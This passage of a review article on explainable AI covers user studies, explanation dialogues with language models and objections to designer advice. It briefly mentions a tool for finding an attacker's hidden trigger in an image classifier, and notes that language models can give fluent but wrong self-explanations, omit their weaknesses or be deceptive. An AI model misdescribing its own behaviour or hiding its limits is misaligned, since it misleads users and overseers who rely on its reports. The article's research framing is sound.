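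Showing failures helps users find the limits of a system. Hoffman and colleagues warn that showing features and successes may make users trust a system too much. For example, a driver who has seen only the stopped lorries has no reason to expect trouble at a bridge.

The last piece of advice is to give an explanation when something triggers the need for one. Software may not detect that moment, so Mueller and colleagues suggest letting users ask. This works for a driver whose car has just done something odd, but less well for one with a mistaken belief that nothing has exposed yet, because that driver doesn't know to ask.

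### Tests with users

The DARPA program's user studies involved about 12,700 people, according to Turek's slides for the agency, *Explainable AI (XAI)*. Researchers guided 1,900 of them through a study, and the rest took part unsupervised, for example online. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions to those that didn't. Explanations improved performance only if the task was hard enough for people to need the help. They were more useful when the AI was wrong, especially in unusual cases, but the effort of interpreting them could make people perform worse.

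These findings support the advice to focus on failures and avoid constant explanation. But the 12,700 people were spread over many studies of different systems, so no single finding rests on all of them, and Turek gives no effect sizes. People's preference for explanations is also weak evidence that they understood them.

Two of the projects Turek describes come closer to testing what users learned or could do. In one, software from Rutgers University and GE Healthcare explained how an algorithm had decided whether a chest scan showed a collapsed lung. It showed radiologists other scans, chosen to teach them how the algorithm decides. The radiologists could then predict the algorithm's answer better than whether the patient had the condition, which suggests they had formed a mental model of the algorithm separate from their own medical judgement.

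The other project, at Carnegie Mellon University, let users search for a hidden trigger that an attacker had planted in an image classifier. Users created altered images, spotted a possible trigger and tested it. People with this tool did better than automated detectors from 2020. This result is encouraging for exploration, but it doesn't show how well the same people would have done without the tool.

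Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, ran a more controlled test independently of Klein's team. They asked people which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat or fibre. Participants answered three questions about each of eight nutrition facts. One measured what they already knew, one came with help, and one measured what they had learned. For some facts, the help came from a simulated AI system. For others, people answered alone and then found out whether they were right, with or without an explanation.

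The table compares the AI's help with simple right-or-wrong feedback. A score of 1 means people corrected all their earlier mistakes, and 0 means no change.

| Help from the AI | People | Gain with AI help | Gain with feedback only | Learning after AI help | Learning after feedback only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 251 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| The same, shown after the person's own first answer | 268 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
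| Explanation without a recommendation | 221 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

All three kinds of AI help led to better decisions at the time. Only the explanation without a recommendation helped people learn more than simple feedback did, and Gajos and Mamykina found the same pattern when they repeated that experiment with 270 people. A typical explanation was that avocados are a significant source of fat. People given only the explanation had to work out which meal to choose, while those who also got a recommendation could simply accept it.

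This is roughly what we would expect from Klein's loop, since similar explanations had different effects depending on how much work they left for the user. The middle row fits less well, because people there had to commit to an answer before they saw the AI's, but that alone did not help them learn more than simple feedback did.

The study does not show that an explanation alone works better than an explanation with a recommendation, because Gajos and Mamykina tested the two in separate experiments and never compared them directly. The simulated AI was also always right, so nobody saw a misleading explanation. A bigger limitation for Klein's purposes is that the explanations were about food. People learned about avocados, for example, but the study doesn't show whether they would have learned when to distrust the AI.

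Klein's team also developed "cognitive tutorials", which teach people about an AI system before or while they use it. Mueller and colleagues recommend training in which users learn a tool's limits by seeing it succeed and fail. XAITK lists the team's guide to writing cognitive tutorials but gives no results from people who used such a tutorial. Alam ran a related test with the MediBot tutorial but measured only how well people felt they understood the system.

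### Language models that explain through dialogue

When Klein's team wrote its advice, an explanation was usually a highlighted image or a list of factors, and few systems could discuss it with the user. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes using the ability of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, to hold such discussions to help people understand the LLMs themselves. In this approach, called agentic interpretability, an LLM works out over a conversation what the user knows and misunderstands, and uses this to help the user form a better mental model of the LLM. It may also offer a clarification the user didn't ask for, which could help the driver who doesn't know what to ask.

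Kim and colleagues contrast this with "inspective" methods, in which researchers examine a model's internal workings directly. In one of their hypothetical examples, a chess program teaches a player a strategy it has found that no human knows. It finds out which ideas the player already grasps, sets puzzles just beyond them, and answers questions. The paper is a proposal and reports no experiment.

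Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues*, tested whether a language model can adapt to a listener in this way. The 277 people in their analysis spent up to 15 minutes learning about Quarto, black holes or the sleep cycle from Llama 3.1, an open model from 2024. For some, the researchers told the model only to act as an explainer, and for others they told it to keep checking what the person understood and adjust its explanations.

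Afterwards, the researchers tested two kinds of understanding. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues, 2023) defines them as comprehension, or "knowing that", and enabledness, or "knowing how". A Quarto player needs to know the rules (comprehension) and be able to spot a winning move (enabledness).

With the extra instructions, the model asked more questions to check understanding, and people sent more messages, 9.3 on average compared with 8.2. They also rated its teaching as more responsive to them, at 4.1 out of 5 compared with 3.7. But they learned about the same amount. Average comprehension was 74.6 percent with the extra instructions and 75.1 percent without, and enabledness was 69.5 percent with them and 67.0 percent without. Neither difference was significant.

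Fichtel and colleagues also looked at 14 conversations in which someone signalled that they hadn't understood. On average, the model's next explanations became easier to read when the topic was sleep or black holes, but about 38 percent more complex when it was Quarto. Readability is a crude measure, since a learner with one wrong idea may need a different explanation more than a simpler one. People who did more of the explaining themselves tended to score slightly better. This fits the research on self-explanation, though people who understood more may have had more to say.

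Llama 3.1 is well behind the models of late 2026, so this result is weak evidence about what current systems can do. Even older models could describe the right procedure. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), researchers gave GPT-4o tutoring conversations with responses from novices and experts, and had it write out the tutors' unstated method in three steps. The steps were to identify the student's specific misunderstanding, choose a way to clear it up, and ask questions that lead students to correct themselves. This is much like what Klein might recommend, but describing a method is easier than using it to help a confused person.

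Chatbots clearly meet the demands for interaction and for explaining when asked. They partly meet the demand for contrast. A user can ask why the model didn't do something else, or change one detail of a request and run it again. Rerunning the request is more reliable because it shows what the model does, while the answer to a question is only the model's description of what it would do.

Failures are harder for a model to explain because, according to Kim and colleagues, models have little understanding of why they perform well on some tasks and badly on others. For example, a model may handle very long documents poorly and fail to mention it. Users can't count on a model to point out its weaknesses unless its developers have tested for them and given it the results.

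### Objections to the advice

Hoffman and colleagues accept that an explanation that suits the listener may misstate what the system computed, but they argue that an explanation has to be judged by what it explains and to whom. A complete and correct account of a complex system would be as complex as the system and probably useful only to its developers, so any shorter account leaves something out. Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty (2023), in *Using Learning Theories to Evolve Human-Centered XAI*, go further, arguing that users may sometimes not need an account of the algorithm at all if they know its limitations or can test it themselves.

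That reply is reasonable for an honest simplification, such as telling a driver that the sun "dazzled" the camera. It doesn't cover explanations that are simply wrong, which a language model can produce as fluently as correct ones. Kim and colleagues suggest that researchers alter a model's internal workings while it explains itself and check whether its explanations match the changes. They have not tried this, and they concede that inspective methods may suit high-stakes uses better, particularly if a model might be deceptive.

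An explanation can also persuade users without helping them understand the system. Mueller and colleagues warn that a persuasive explanation can lead users to trust a system that doesn't deserve it. Participants in Fichtel's study rated one version of the model's teaching higher but learned no more from it. The best defence is to test whether users can predict what the system will do. Kim and colleagues propose a test for language models in which a person discusses with a model what it counts as a good answer, then tries to predict how it will judge new answers. The test has to include unusual cases, because a persuasive but false account could still predict the ordinary ones correctly.

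A more practical worry is that people may not want to explore. Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty note that people often ignore AI explanations, much as they skip privacy policies. Buschmeier and colleagues say that a long explanation aimed at deep understanding can be unnecessary or even annoying. In the nutrition study, people who enjoy effortful thinking learned more than others did from explanations without recommendations, scoring 0.39 compared with 0.26.

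Cortiñas-Lorenzo and Doherty would ask for this effort only where the benefit is high. That seems right, but the designer still has to decide whether to require it. The people who most need to explore may skip it if it is optional, while withholding the system's recommendation to make users think may annoy those who only wanted an answer.

Finally, human explainers may be a poor template for machines. The friend who explained the car's braking knew how such systems fail, but a language model explaining its own behaviour is more like someone asked to explain how they recognise a face. A text-only system also can't see a listener's expression or gestures, as Fichtel and colleagues point out. Software can, however, rerun the same case with one detail changed as often as the user likes, which no human explainer can do for a past event.

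Kim and colleagues observe that AI models have changed dramatically while human thinking has not. Klein's advice about learners therefore applies to AI explanations more easily than his description of explainers does, because the explainers he describes usually know something about the device that they can pass on.
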